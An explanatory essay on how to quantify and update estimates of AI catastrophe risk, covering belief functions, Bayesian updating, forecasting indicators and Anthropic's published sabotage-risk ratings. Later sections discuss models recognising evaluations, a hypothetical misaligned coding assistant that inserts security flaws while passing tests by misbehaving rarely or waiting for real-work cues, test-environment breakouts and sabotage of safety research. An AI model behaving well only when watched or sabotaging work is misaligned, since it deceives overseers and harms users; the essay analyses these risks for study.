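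If you have seen only three faces of a six-sided die, one with a star and two blank, a question about the next roll has at least three reasonable answers.

| Measure | What it asks | Calculation | Answer for a star |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief | How strong is the evidence for a star? | One known star out of six faces | 1/6, or 17% |
| Plausibility | How much remains after removing the evidence against a star? | Six faces minus two known blanks | 4/6, or 67% |
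| Probability | How likely is a star? | One star among the three known faces | 1/3, or 33% |

"Belief" here means the strength of the evidence in favour of an event, which is different from a credence. The gap between belief and plausibility comes from the three unseen faces. Lohn writes a triplet of certainty that the event will happen, certainty that it won't, and ignorance, which for the die is [1/6, 2/6, 3/6]. If you had seen all six faces, ignorance would be zero, and belief, plausibility and probability would be equal.

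Evidence for a claim and evidence against it need separate numbers, as a courtroom example shows. If a witness who is 80% reliable accuses someone, the jury has 80% belief in that person's guilt. The other 20% isn't evidence of innocence, because an unreliable witness might still have named the right person. The triplet is therefore [0.8, 0, 0.2], for belief in guilt, belief in innocence and uncertainty.

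Two experts who are each 20% certain of an AI catastrophe might mean different things. Written as [evidence for, evidence against, unknown], one might mean [0.2, 0, 0.8], with no evidence against a catastrophe and a great deal unknown, while the other means [0.2, 0.8, 0], with strong evidence against it and nothing unknown. The first expert might change their mind after one good experiment, while the second claims to need no more evidence. Lohn therefore suggests that policymakers keep asking for the probability but also ask how strong the evidence is on each side.

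Lohn's argument starts from the idea that probability suits randomness better than ignorance. Many philosophers and statisticians would disagree, and *It's all in your head* (2026) defends using credences for both. But precise probabilities can look odd when someone knows very little. Sentz and Ferson (2002), in *Combination of Evidence in Dempster-Shafer Theory*, describe an engineer who assigns a 30% probability to one component having caused a failure and knows nothing about the other two suspects. Dividing the remaining 70% equally gives those two 35% each, so each looks more suspect than the component the engineer studied. Dempster–Shafer theory lets the engineer assign 70% to "one of the other two" without dividing it.

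### Combining two experts

The theory also has rules for combining independent sources. In one of Lohn's examples, expert A holds [0.15, 0.85, 0] and expert B holds [0.2, 0.8, 0]. The first step is to multiply every part of A's view by every part of B's.

| Expert A | Expert B | Product | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe, 0.15 | Catastrophe, 0.2 | 0.03 | They agree on catastrophe |
| No catastrophe, 0.85 | No catastrophe, 0.8 | 0.68 | They agree on no catastrophe |
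| Catastrophe, 0.15 | No catastrophe, 0.8 | 0.12 | Conflict |
| No catastrophe, 0.85 | Catastrophe, 0.2 | 0.17 | Conflict |

The conflict adds up to 0.12 + 0.17 = 0.29. Yager's rule treats all of it as ignorance, which gives [0.03, 0.68, 0.29]. Dempster's rule discards the conflict and divides the rest by 1 − 0.29 = 0.71 so that it adds up to 1 again, which gives [0.03 ÷ 0.71, 0.68 ÷ 0.71, 0] = [0.042, 0.958, 0]. Belief in catastrophe is similar under both rules (3% and 4.2%), but its plausibility is 32% under Yager's and 4.2% under Dempster's.

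Dempster's rule combines one expert's 15% and another's 20% into 4.2% because it in effect assumes that both experts started at 50% and that each then found separate evidence that lowered their estimate. If they had both started at 1%, their separate evidence would have raised their estimates, and Bayes' rule would give a combined probability of about 81%. (Multiply the experts' odds and divide by the starting odds: 15/85 × 20/80 ÷ 1/99 = 4.37.) Most people's starting point for an unprecedented catastrophe is far below 50%, so applying Dempster's rule to two worried experts could badly understate the risk.

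If the experts have read the same articles, neither calculation is right, because their evidence isn't separate. Lohn recommends logarithmic pooling for such cases, a kind of averaging that would give about 17% here.

How the analyst treats ignorance matters even more than the choice of rule. The next table uses the same 15% and 20% but shows different ways of interpreting the rest of each expert's view. In the last two rows, the analyst considers both experts only 30% reliable and counts the other 70% as ignorance.

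| The rest of each expert's view | Rule | Combined belief | Combined plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ignorance | Either | 32% | 100% |
| All certainty of no catastrophe | Dempster | 4.2% | 4.2% |
| All certainty of no catastrophe | Yager | 3% | 32% |
| Certainty of no catastrophe, 30% reliable | Dempster | 7.8% | 58% |
| Certainty of no catastrophe, 30% reliable | Yager | 7.6% | 59% |

The combined belief can therefore range from 3% to 32%. An analyst who has only the experts' percentages must guess which row applies, so the method is of little use unless someone asks the extra questions first.

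Strong conflict between sources can make Dempster's rule give absurd results. Sentz and Ferson retell an example from the computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh. One doctor is 99% sure that a patient has meningitis and gives a brain tumour 1%. Another is 99% sure of concussion and also gives a tumour 1%. The tumour is the only diagnosis they both allow, so Dempster's rule makes it 100% certain. Yager's rule more sensibly gives the tumour a belief of 0.01% and treats the remaining 99.99% as ignorance.

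In fairness to Dempster's rule, each doctor had completely ruled out the other's diagnosis, and if both were right to do so, only the tumour is left. Ordinary Bayesian methods give the same answer. If each doctor had instead given 1% to the other's diagnosis and 98% to their own, the combined figure for a tumour would be only about 0.5%. Experts should therefore almost never rule anything out completely. With Yager's rule, the order in which an analyst combines three or more sources can change the result. The analyst can avoid this by multiplying all the sources together before turning the conflict into ignorance.

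### Turning ignorance back into a probability

Lohn's way of converting a triplet into a probability is harder to defend. He divides the certainty of catastrophe by the sum of the certainties for and against it, leaving ignorance out. An expert who holds [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] knows almost nothing, but the formula gives 0.001 ÷ 0.004, or 25%. Lohn says in a footnote that ignorance works like a starting probability of 50%. Splitting the ignorance equally between the two outcomes would fit that description better and gives 0.001 + 0.498, or 49.9%.

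| Triplet | Leaving ignorance out | Splitting it equally |
|---|---|---|
| The die: [1/6, 2/6, 3/6] | 33% | 42% |
| An expert who knows almost nothing: [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] | 25% | 49.9% |
| An expert with no ignorance: [0.25, 0.75, 0] | 25% | 25% |
| A worried group: [0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998] | 25% | 49.95% |
| A sceptical group: [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5] | 0.1% | 25.05% |

Lohn uses the last two triplets to suggest that two forecasters who estimate the risk at 25% and 0.1%, a 250-fold difference, might have the same belief in catastrophe and disagree only about the evidence against it. This is possible if they convert ignorance into probability as he does. If they instead split ignorance equally between catastrophe and no catastrophe, the same two triplets give probabilities that differ only twofold, and nobody who is 50% ignorant could put the risk at 0.1%.

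Equal splitting isn't obviously right either. It fits Alexander's view that someone with no knowledge should say 50%, but the result depends on how many outcomes the analyst lists. If the options are extinction, permanent disempowerment and neither, each gets a third. Without a further assumption about how to divide the unknown 0.996, the triplet [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] is compatible with any probability from 0.1% to 99.7%.

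### Pearl's objection

In *Reasoning with Belief Functions* (1990), the computer scientist Judea Pearl objects that a belief function measures the probability that the evidence *proves* a claim, when decision-makers usually want the probability that the claim is true.

In his example, Mary has made either a ham or a turkey sandwich. Peter will guess which by tossing a coin, and Paul wins $1,000 if Peter is right. Paul has a 50% chance of winning whatever the filling is. But his belief in winning, in the technical sense, is zero, because neither heads nor tails guarantees a win while the filling is unknown. If Mary tells him the filling, whether it is ham or turkey, one side of the coin guarantees a win, so his belief rises to 50%. Someone who made decisions based on belief would therefore pay to learn the filling, although the answer can't affect their chances.

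Dempster-Shafer theory is meant to represent ignorance, but it can also hide it. Suppose one of three prisoners, each equally likely, will be executed. The first asks a jailer to name one of the other two who will be released, and the jailer names the second. If nobody knows how the jailer chooses when both of the others will be released, the first prisoner's risk could be anywhere from 0 to 50%. Dempster's rule hides this range by giving both belief and plausibility as exactly 50%.

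Shafer (1992), in *Response to the Discussion of Belief Functions*, replies that Dempster's rule requires independent evidence from an unbiased source, and the jailer in the prisoner puzzle is biased because he never names the prisoner who asks. People who use ordinary probability carelessly also get the puzzle wrong. This is a good defence of the theory, but it helps less with applying the theory to AI risk, where experts who read one another's work aren't independent and companies choose which incidents to disclose.

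Pearl concedes that belief functions offer "a rich language for describing the evidence gathered". They also answer some practical questions directly. In a 1999 post, *Re: Bayesian Networks and Belief Functions*, he describes a teacher who hates working on Tuesdays and will get out of it if the timetable allows. The teacher wants to know the probability of being *forced* to work on a Tuesday, which is what belief measures.

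Pearl also thinks the theory could help interpret what people say. Someone who says "I think it's true, but I'm only 20% sure" usually hopes to make the listener more confident. Pearl would treat the statement as evidence that multiplies the odds by 1 ÷ (1 − 0.2), or 1.25. A listener who put the risk of catastrophe at 1% would move to about 1.25% after hearing an AI expert say this about it. If the expert meant 20% as a probability, that would be a serious misreading, so it is worth asking what the expert meant.

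Pearl's criticism therefore does not invalidate Lohn's two extra questions. Their answers describe the evidence, and policymakers can use them to see why experts disagree. But when a decision depends on how likely a catastrophe is, someone still has to judge the probability, and neither belief nor plausibility can replace that judgment.

### Using a range of credences

A simpler way to express ignorance is to give a range. *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (2026) gives the example of an evaluator who says an AI model has a 25% to 50% chance of producing inaccurate information, instead of saying 40%. Such a range is called an imprecise probability, and it means that the evidence doesn't favour any single value within it.

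Someone with an imprecise probability of 1% to 20% for an event might pay no more than £1 for a ticket that pays £100 if the event happens, insist on at least £20 to sell one, and refuse to trade at any price in between. Someone who instead spreads their belief over that range as a probability distribution has a single average probability, and so a single fair price for the ticket.

Refusing to give a single probability is a problem when a government has to choose. Suppose a safeguard costs $1 billion and would prevent a $100 billion loss, so it is worth buying if the risk is above 1%. If the risk is given as a range from 0.1% to 10%, the expected saving is between $100 million and $10 billion, and the government can't tell from the range whether to buy the safeguard.

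One reply is to agree in advance which end of the range to use. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) explains that a cautious regulator can use the upper end, deliberately overestimating the risk, while one that wants to avoid unnecessary rules can use the lower end. This produces a decision, but a cautious regulator would act more forcefully if analysts became less certain and widened the range, even without new evidence of danger.

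It also helps that many decisions don't depend on where in the range the true probability lies. A $50 million safeguard would be worth buying even at 0.1%, and a $20 billion one would not be worth buying even at 10%. For the $1 billion safeguard, the range correctly shows that the evidence doesn't settle the question, which a single figure of 3% would have hidden.

A very wide range may also never narrow. Suppose an analyst claims to know nothing and allows every credence between 0 and 100%. Researchers then find evidence that is 100 times more likely if the danger is real than if it isn't. This raises a credence of 1% to about 50%, but it raises a credence of one in a billion only to about one in ten million, and the range includes even smaller credences. The updated range therefore still covers everything between 0 and 100%, and no amount of such evidence would narrow it.

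The usual answer is to leave out extreme credences from the start. If an analyst began with a range of 1% to 50%, evidence that multiplied the odds by 100 would change it to about 50% to 99%, which is barely narrower. A second, independent finding of the same strength would change it to about 99% to 99.99%. The analyst would have to defend the original limits with the kinds of argument that Narayanan and Kapoor find too weak to support a single figure. But the claim that a risk is between 1% and 50% is easier to defend than the claim that it is 7%.

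## How should an assessment change when evidence arrives?

Bayes' rule shows how new evidence should change a probability, and it works the same way for a single figure as for each value in a range. It is easiest to use with odds. A 5% chance is the same as odds of 1 to 19. The rule is:

**new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio**

The likelihood ratio is how much more probable the evidence is if the scenario is true than if it is false. If a finding is three times as probable when the scenario is true, odds of 1 to 19 become 3 to 19, and the probability rises from 5% to 3/22, or about 13.6%. A second, independent finding of the same strength would raise the odds to 9 to 19, a probability of about 32%.

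An analyst has to judge how likely the evidence would be if the danger were real and how likely it would be if it were not. People often forget the second probability. Suppose researchers catch an AI model lying in an experiment. If 30% of dangerous models and 10% of harmless ones would lie there, the ratio of the two probabilities is 3, and the finding is evidence of danger. If 90% of both would lie, the ratio is 1, and the finding is no evidence of danger, even if the transcript is alarming.

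People who disagree about the risk can agree on a finding's likelihood ratio, both update on it correctly, and still be far apart. A ratio of 3 raises a sceptic's estimate from 0.1% to 0.3% and a worried person's from 50% to 75%.

### Why expected evidence should already count

Suppose an analyst thinks next month's study is equally likely to leave their credence at 20% or at 2%. They should be at 11% today, halfway between the two. If they said 5%, they would sell a ticket that pays £100 in a catastrophe for about £5, while expecting it to be worth £11 to them on average a month later. In general, for a scenario H and possible evidence E:

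**P(H) = P(H|E) × P(E) + P(H|not E) × P(not E)**

The right-hand side is the average of the two possible future credences, weighted by how likely each one is. It has to equal the present credence.

Joseph Carlsmith applied this to AI in his 2023 essay *Predictable updating about AI risk*. He noticed that many people became much more worried each time a better model came out, even when they had expected it to be better. In one example, someone gives an 80% chance that GPT-6, which was then a distant prospect, will be "scary smart". They would put the risk of catastrophe at 50% if it is and 10% if it isn't, so their estimate should already be 42%. Someone who gives the same 80% chance but finds it hard to take a distant system seriously might put the risks at 20% and 10%, which gives 18%. They might then jump to 50% when the system arrives as they had predicted.

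Carlsmith thinks he made a similar mistake. His 5% estimate implied a risk of only about 8% if advanced systems were built, but he expected to be more frightened than an 8% risk would suggest when he faced one.

How people expect to feel later isn't always a good guide to risk. Carlsmith points out that someone with a fear of flying shouldn't treat the panic they expect to feel on the plane as a reason to think a crash is more likely. He trusts his future self more about AI, mainly because that self will have seen more evidence, though this is a judgement call. By the same reasoning, if he would later find advanced AI less frightening than expected, he should lower his estimate of the risk.

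The averaging rule also limits the chance of large increases. A person should assign at most a 1 in *x* chance to their credence ever reaching *x* times its current value. Someone at 1%, for example, should assign at most a 1 in 10 chance to ever reaching 10%. If they thought they had a 60% chance of later reaching 2%, those futures alone would contribute 1.2% to the average, which is already more than their current 1%.

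A very low estimate therefore implies great confidence that future evidence won't raise it far. Carlsmith takes a figure of one in five million from the philosopher David Thorstad, who has since called it too generous and doubts that such estimates make sense. Anyone who holds that figure should think there is at most a one in 50,000 chance that their estimate will ever reach 1%. The same arithmetic applies to a sceptic who is waiting for scientific journals to publish serious work on the danger. If they think there is a 10% chance of a convincing paper, and it would raise their estimate to 1%, their estimate should already be at least 0.1%.

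### When a steady drift is a mistake

Weighted by probability, the possible changes in confidence have to average zero, but one direction can be much more likely than the other. Carlsmith imagines someone who is 99% sure who won an election and is about to open a newspaper. Their confidence will almost certainly rise to 100%, and the 1% chance that it falls to zero balances that small rise.

A sensible person can even expect to become more worried about something that probably won't happen. In an example Carlsmith credits to the researcher Katja Grace, you are in a boat and think there is an 80% chance of a waterfall two miles ahead. If there isn't one, a sign after one mile will say so. One waterfall in ten is big enough to kill you, so your risk of dying is 8%. You will probably see no sign, and your estimated risk of dying will then rise to 10%.

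Similarly, people who expect artificial general intelligence within decades but think humanity will probably survive it should grow somewhat more worried as it gets closer, though only up to a limit. Passing the place where the sign would have been can only raise the boater's estimate from 8% to 10%. A boater who jumps to 50% must have learned something about the size of the waterfall, or the earlier 8% was wrong.

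Other sceptics should expect to become calmer. If they think the danger is small because researchers will soon learn to check models' goals, their worry should fall as that research succeeds. If they grow more worried every year while AI develops roughly as they predicted, they are probably making a mistake.

A single forecast that climbs steadily is little evidence that it started too low. In an example from *Geometric Intuition for a Surprising Result*, a hypothesis starts at 50%. New data should raise it to 60% on average if it is true and lower it to 40% on average if it is false, so the overall average stays at 50%. *What's BLUF?* argues that someone who starts at 60% should on average move towards 100% as information arrives, but this is true only of events that do happen. One in ten of a good forecaster's 10% predictions should end up at 100%. Such predictions can be shown to be too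 low only over many questions, if far more than a tenth of them end that way.

Credences can also swing too much. *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2021) showed that the movement in a rational person's belief should on average equal the uncertainty it removes. Movement is the sum of the squared changes, and the uncertainty of a credence *p* is *p*(1 − *p*). A credence of 10% has an uncertainty of 0.09, so a rational person who starts there and eventually learns the answer should have an average total movement of 0.09. Someone who moves between 10% and 20% ten times has already exceeded that average, with a total movement of 10 × 0.1², or 0.10.

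One record like that could be bad luck, but a group of them would suggest that people are reacting to noise. Grace's more charitable explanation is that people can keep only some of the evidence in mind at a time. In that case, it may be better to average one's estimates from several days than to publish the latest.

### How much silence should reassure

A lack of warning signs is evidence of safety only if a dangerous system would probably have produced some. Suppose an analyst puts the chance that a model is dangerously misaligned at 10%, and a safe model would show no warning signs 95% of the time.

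| Chance that a misaligned model shows no sign | Risk if there is no sign | Risk if there is a sign |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2.3% | 64% |
| 90% | 9.5% | 18% |

Seeing no warning signs cuts the estimated risk by more than three-quarters in the top row, but barely changes it in the bottom row, where even a misaligned model would nearly always show none.

Which row is closer to the truth depends partly on whether models can distinguish tests from real use. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 AI models a mixture of transcripts from both. Given one transcript of each kind, a model would rate the test as more test-like 76% to 89% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 50% for guessing. In each of the three closed model families, the newest model did best. But Li and colleagues asked the models directly, so the results don't show how often a model considers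 whether it is being tested when nobody asks.

Some evidence suggests that models recognize when they are being tested. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) reports internal signs of test recognition in about 26% of the problems in one coding benchmark, compared with under 1% of real conversations.

A model can recognise a test without cheating on it. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Knecht and others, who found that models' behaviour changed little when the models said they were being tested. It also cites evidence that noticing a test, acting on this and controlling the reaction are separate abilities. To produce a clean result on purpose, a misaligned model would need all three abilities and a reason to hide. If the analyst thinks 60% of misaligned models would manage this, and the rest would produce a clean result 20% of the time,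 a misaligned model has a 68% chance of a clean result overall. A clean result then lowers the risk from 10% to 7.4%.

Running more tests doesn't necessarily help. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical coding assistant that is equally likely to be aligned or misaligned. If misaligned, it has the goal of slipping security flaws into its code. A company runs 1,000 tests, finds no flaws, and releases the assistant for 10,000 real tasks.

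| What a misaligned assistant would do | Chance it passes all 1,000 tests | Risk of misalignment after a pass |
|---|---|---|
| Insert flaws at random in 1% of tasks | 0.004% | 0.004% |
| Plan ahead, but be unable to tell tests from real work | 37% | 27% |
| Plan ahead and recognise every test | 100% | 50% |

The first row shows the naive argument for testing, which makes the assistant look almost perfectly safe. In the second row, the assistant does best by misbehaving about once in 1,000 tasks, so it often escapes detection but inserts only about ten flaws after release. Realistic tests therefore limit the damage even when they fail to catch the assistant. In the last row, the tests provide no information about the assistant's intentions.

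A misaligned assistant may be able to pass tests without recognising them as tests. If it expects real work to contain a clear clue that no tester could fake, it can behave perfectly until that clue appears, and running more tests would not expose it. Kovařík and colleagues warn against taking such simple models too literally, but the models do show that how much evidence a clean test record provides depends on what we assume about the system.

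*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) therefore treats safety claims as conjectures that must survive severe tests. A severe test is one that a dangerous model would probably fail, as in the 20% row of the first table. Even then, a pass supports claims about behaviour within the tested range but can't rule out different behaviour outside it, as *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) argues.

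### No catastrophe so far

The same reasoning applies to the whole history of AI. *Against The Generalized Anti-Caution Argument*, an Astral Codex Ten post, uses the example of sending weapons to Ukraine to compare two theories, one that each new type of weapon has a 2% chance of provoking a nuclear strike and one that it has no chance. Someone who starts with even odds and sees three deliveries without a strike should lower their probability for the first theory only to 48.5%.

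Someone who is 50% confident that each new generation of AI carries a 2% risk of catastrophe, rather than no risk, would have to see about 109 generations pass without one before their confidence fell to 10%. Nobody has nearly that much experience with advanced AI.

The lack of a catastrophe so far is even weaker evidence about more capable systems. Suppose one person thinks AI becomes dangerous only once it can outplan its overseers, and another thinks it never will. Both expect today's systems to cause no catastrophe, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the lack of one shouldn't change either person's view. A third person who predicted a 50% chance of catastrophe by now should become less confident in the theory behind that forecast.

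Carlsmith recalls someone who would accept experimental evidence as a reason for concern but only theoretical arguments as a reason for comfort. He objects that evidence doesn't work that way. If seeing a warning sign would raise an estimate of the risk, not seeing one must lower it at least slightly, but the two changes needn't be the same size. If 5% of dangerous systems and 0.1% of safe ones would give a clear warning, a warning multiplies the odds of danger by 50, while the absence of one reduces them by only about 5%.

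### Common errors in weighing evidence

Related findings are easy to mistake for independent evidence. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) describes ten hypothetical research papers that each suggest a new AI system isn't secretly pursuing its own aims, but all rely on the same theory of how AI systems behave.

Suppose the risk starts at 50%, and ten papers based on the same theory would each halve the odds if taken alone. If we treat the papers as independent, together they divide the odds by 1,024 and lower the risk to 0.1%. But if there is a 20% chance that the theory is wrong, and that the papers would then have had the same results even if the system were dangerous, the risk is still about 17%. An eleventh paper based on the same theory would barely lower it.

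Bowkis and colleagues suggest drawing a network of which findings depend on which assumptions. But an analyst can only draw the connections they know about, and some are hard to see. For example, if copies of one AI system did all the research, they might all make the same mistake without any human reviewer noticing. In most sciences, later experiments would expose the mistake, but here a company might discover it only after releasing a dangerous system.

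A vivid incident can shift people's confidence too much even when they expected something like it. Carlsmith describes reading about an experiment in which 25 AI characters lived in a simulated village and organised a Valentine's Day party. He felt more inclined to believe that he was living in a simulation himself, although a year earlier he would have said that such experiments were very likely to happen.

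It helps to ask how probable the incident seemed beforehand. Suppose an analyst gives a catastrophic scenario a 5% probability, and thinks the chance of some embarrassing AI failure this year is 95% if the scenario is true and 90% if it is false. When such a failure happens, the analyst's estimate should rise to about 5.3%. The details of the failure may justify a larger change, for instance if the system hid its actions in a way that nobody had thought possible.

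Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, found that people in an experiment and in betting and financial markets generally reacted too much to weak evidence and too little to strong evidence. An analyst who has trained themselves to stay calm about every headline should therefore also worry about missing the rare finding that ought to change their mind.

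Tests lose most of their value once nearly every model gets top marks. If a dangerous model has a 99% chance of scoring above 95% and a harmless one has a 97% chance, a score above 95% multiplies the odds that a model is dangerous by only 1.02. Once models get top marks on a test of a dangerous skill, a company can no longer use that test to argue that its model lacks the skill. On tests of good behaviour, the few failures are often more informative than the average score.

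People also move thresholds after AI crosses them. Someone says a machine that could do a certain job would be alarming, and when a machine does it, they decide the job never required real intelligence. Carlsmith suspects this is partly because the world still feels ordinary on the day the threshold is crossed. He also accepts that the new view is sometimes right, since computers learned to beat people at chess without becoming dangerous. But anyone who drops a threshold should explain what they have learned about it, and should trust their next threshold a little less.

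The opposite mistake is to stick to an old estimate for the sake of consistency. If someone once gave a probability of one in five million and now finds 20% more reasonable, the first number was probably badly wrong, since they are unlikely to have seen evidence strong enough to justify the change by Bayes' rule. Carlsmith advises them to "just say oops" and try to get the new number right.

### Evidence that changes only confidence

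Some findings should change how firmly an analyst holds an estimate without changing the estimate itself. Analyst A's 10% estimate that the next model will break out of its test environment rests on the equivalent of observing ten models, one of which broke out. The last column of the table shows how far one further breakout would move that estimate, which is a simple measure of its resilience.

| What A learns | Estimate | After one further breakout |
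|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | 10% | 18.2% |
| Of 100 more models, 10 broke out | 10% | 10.8% |
| Half of A's original evidence is worthless | 10% | 25% |
| Of 100 more models, none broke out | 0.9% | 1.8% |

Only the last finding changes the likelihood. The second row makes A's estimate much firmer and the third makes it shakier.

Losing evidence leaves an estimate unchanged only if the lost evidence was balanced. If all of it pointed towards safety, the estimate has to go back up. Suppose an analyst lowers the probability that a model is misaligned from 10% to 2.3% after a clean test, then learns that a misaligned model would have passed 90% of the time. The analyst should raise the probability to 9.5%.

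*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* mentions an outside evaluator that declined to give an alignment assessment because the model seemed to recognise that it was being evaluated. The refusal removes a reason for reassurance but isn't in itself a sign of misalignment. Readers should therefore move back towards their pre-test estimate of how likely misalignment is, and go above it only if they think misaligned models are more likely to notice tests.

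### Deciding in advance what would change the estimate

Analysts can avoid most of these errors more easily if they write down beforehand what they expect and how they would respond. For each indicator they choose, they can record three numbers: the chance that it occurs, their estimate of the scenario's probability if it does, and their estimate if it doesn't.

An analyst's current probability for a scenario must equal the average of the probabilities they would move to, weighted by the chance of each outcome. If an analyst gives a scenario a 5% probability, thinks an indicator has a 20% chance of occurring by a set date, and would move to 15% if it occurred, they must move to 2.5% if it doesn't, because 0.2 × 15% + 0.8 × 2.5% = 5%. An analyst who can't accept the fall to 2.5% has to change one of the other numbers. Once the date has passed, anyone can check whether the analyst revised the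 estimate as they said they would.

*Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) describes a method the Forecasting Research Institute developed for finding good indicators. A conditional tree is a diagram that starts with today's estimate and branches according to whether certain events happen. Each branch ends with a revised estimate. The final question in this study was whether AI would cause human extinction by 2100.

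The team interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters for about an hour each. It asked them for events that had at least a 10% chance of happening and would significantly change their estimate, usually at three dates between 2030 and 2070. Staff then turned the answers into 75 questions with exact rules for deciding the outcome. For example, "AI takes control of people's lives" is too vague to check, so one question was whether, by 2030, AI systems would do something like stopping at least 5% of a country's voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election.

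Eight superforecasters spent about a minute on each question. The team selected the most promising questions, and the superforecasters then spent around 20 minutes on each of those.

McCaslin and colleagues compared questions by calculating how much of a person's uncertainty about extinction each answer would remove on average. An answer that settled whether extinction will happen would score 100%, and an irrelevant one would score zero. The measure accounts for how likely an event is, so a dramatic event that almost certainly won't happen scores poorly. The indicator that would move an analyst from 5% to either 15% or 2.5% scores about 10%.

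Among questions due for an answer by 2030, the new ones were on average nine times as informative as popular AI questions from forecasting websites, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.025). Among questions with later dates, the new ones were eleven times as informative, but that difference wasn't statistically significant.

Even so, the best question scored only 6.34%. That question was whether, by 2050, AI would unintentionally kill more than a million people and experts would then judge that the world's response had not noticeably reduced the risk. The superforecasters gave this a 6% chance, so they would probably learn little from waiting for it.

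Some of the highest averages were also high because of a single respondent. One superforecaster gave a 0.5% chance that AI systems would shut many people out of voting, banking or other parts of life by 2030, but would raise their probability of extinction from 0.1% to 10% if that happened. The question scored 25% for that person and 3.55% on average. For every question, at least one person would have learned little or nothing from the answer.

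The same event can make some people more worried and others less. In a separate survey, the most informative question for the 11 worried experts was whether the world would still lack an aligned AGI by 2070. A "yes" would make them more worried on average but make the superforecasters slightly less worried, perhaps because the superforecasters would take it to mean that nobody had built AGI at all. An indicator therefore needs a written explanation of what it would show.

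The experts also expected to learn much less from the 2030 questions, which scored 0.63% on average, than from the later ones, which averaged 5.9%. If they are right, watching these indicators for several years will settle very little of the dispute.

Forecasters often struggled to give consistent answers at first. Some implied that the indicator and extinction were more likely to happen together than extinction was to happen at all. Seven superforecasters answered two surveys, and two of them raised their overall estimates about fourfold from the first to the second, one from 0.1% to 0.4% and the other from 1% to 4.2%. McCaslin and colleagues don't know whether news or thinking through the scenarios caused the increases, which were larger than many of the shifts these forecasters had predicted from individual indicators.

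Those superforecasters also estimated the combined effect of four leading indicators. Their average estimate of the probability of extinction would rise to 10.7 times its starting level if all four happened, and fall to about 0.3 times that level if none did. Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) opened ten of the project's questions to public forecasts. McCaslin and colleagues suggest surveying the participants again once the 2030 questions have answers, to see whether they change their minds as much as they predicted.

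## How have published assessments been revised so far?

When Joseph Carlsmith raised his estimate of existential risk from 5% to above 10%, he didn't say which of his six premises he had reassessed. Other assessors have since published fuller records of their revisions. Anthropic rated the risk from its own misaligned models four times between October 2025 and August 2026, and forecasters have moved their dates for advanced AI back and then forward again. Readers can learn most from a revision if the assessor explains what prompted it and why the estimate changed by that much, and they can trust it more if outsiders can check the evidence.

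### Four ratings in ten months

| Published | Models assessed | Anthropic's rating |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | Very low, but not fully negligible |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Very low but not negligible |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | Very low, but higher than for previous models |
| August 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 and an unreleased "Model 2" | Low |

The ratings concern the risk that a model working inside a powerful organisation might misuse its position, for example by distorting safety research, and so make a later catastrophe more likely. In its February and April reports, Anthropic prioritised actions that could raise the likelihood of a global catastrophe by about half, for example from 10% to 15%.

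In October 2025, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) expressed moderate confidence that Opus 4 had no consistent dangerous goals and couldn't reliably carry out complex sabotage without being caught. One of the main reasons was that the model often failed at complex tasks that took more than tens of minutes of independent work.

By February that reason had weakened, and similarity to earlier models mattered more. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on Opus 4.6 argued that people had used the previous model, Opus 4.5, widely enough for signs of a dangerous goal to have appeared. None had, and Opus 4.6 closely resembled Opus 4.5. Anthropic admitted that this argument can't show in advance that all its future models will be safe. It repeated the rating later that month in its *Risk Report* (2026), its first report to cover several kinds of catastrophe.

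In April, Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) gave less weight to the argument from similarity because Mythos Preview was further ahead of its predecessor than earlier models had been of theirs. Mythos Preview could do many tasks that take a specialist hours or days, and staff let it work more independently. Anthropic called it the best-aligned model it had released and thought the company's monitoring had improved, but it had found errors in its own training, monitoring, evaluation and security. It concluded that the overall risk had risen.

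The April revision states its causes clearly but doesn't show how large the change was. "Very low, but higher" could describe a risk that had grown by 10% or tenfold.

The category also changed. In February it included innocent mistakes that a model might make in high-stakes situations, but Anthropic excluded "honest mistakes" in April and August. The number of routes to harm went from nine in October to eight in February, six in April and eight in August. The April figure left out harm through outside customers because only a few of them had access to Mythos Preview. Including innocent mistakes in the August report could only have raised the risk or left it the same, so the change in labels may understate the real increase.

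Even the boundary between "very low" and "low" is unclear, and a move from one to the other doesn't tell readers much when writers use "low" to include "very low". In February, Anthropic rated three of its four risk categories as "very low" or "very low but not negligible", then wrote that risks were "low" for all of them. In June, two months before the formal change, Anthropic wrote in its system card for Mythos 5 that its assessment of alignment risk "remains that risk is low". The evaluator METR used both terms for a single conclusion in its review of the October 2025 report.

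### How the August argument works

Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) replaced the earlier lists of reasons with something closer to a formula. The company first set aside deliberately created misalignment and any route to harm outside its list of eight, then divided the rest into three kinds.

Known misalignment is the kind that the company has reason to think exists, usually because it has seen examples. Unknown misalignment may be pervasive, affecting a model's behaviour in a wide range of situations, or context-dependent, appearing only in situations narrow enough for testers to miss. For each kind, the calculation is:

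**expected harm = probability that it exists × harm if it does × share of that harm that safeguards fail to prevent**

| Kind of misalignment | Probability | Harm if it exists | Share unprevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | High | Low | Low |
| Unknown and pervasive | Very low | Not rated | Somewhat low |
| Unknown and context-dependent | Low when combined with harm | Low when combined with probability | Low |

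Splitting the risk this way lets critics dispute each estimate separately. Mowshowitz accepts that pervasive misalignment is very unlikely but disputes the accompanying rating of "somewhat low". He reasons that if such misalignment existed, Anthropic would have failed to notice it, so there is little reason to expect its safeguards to limit the damage.

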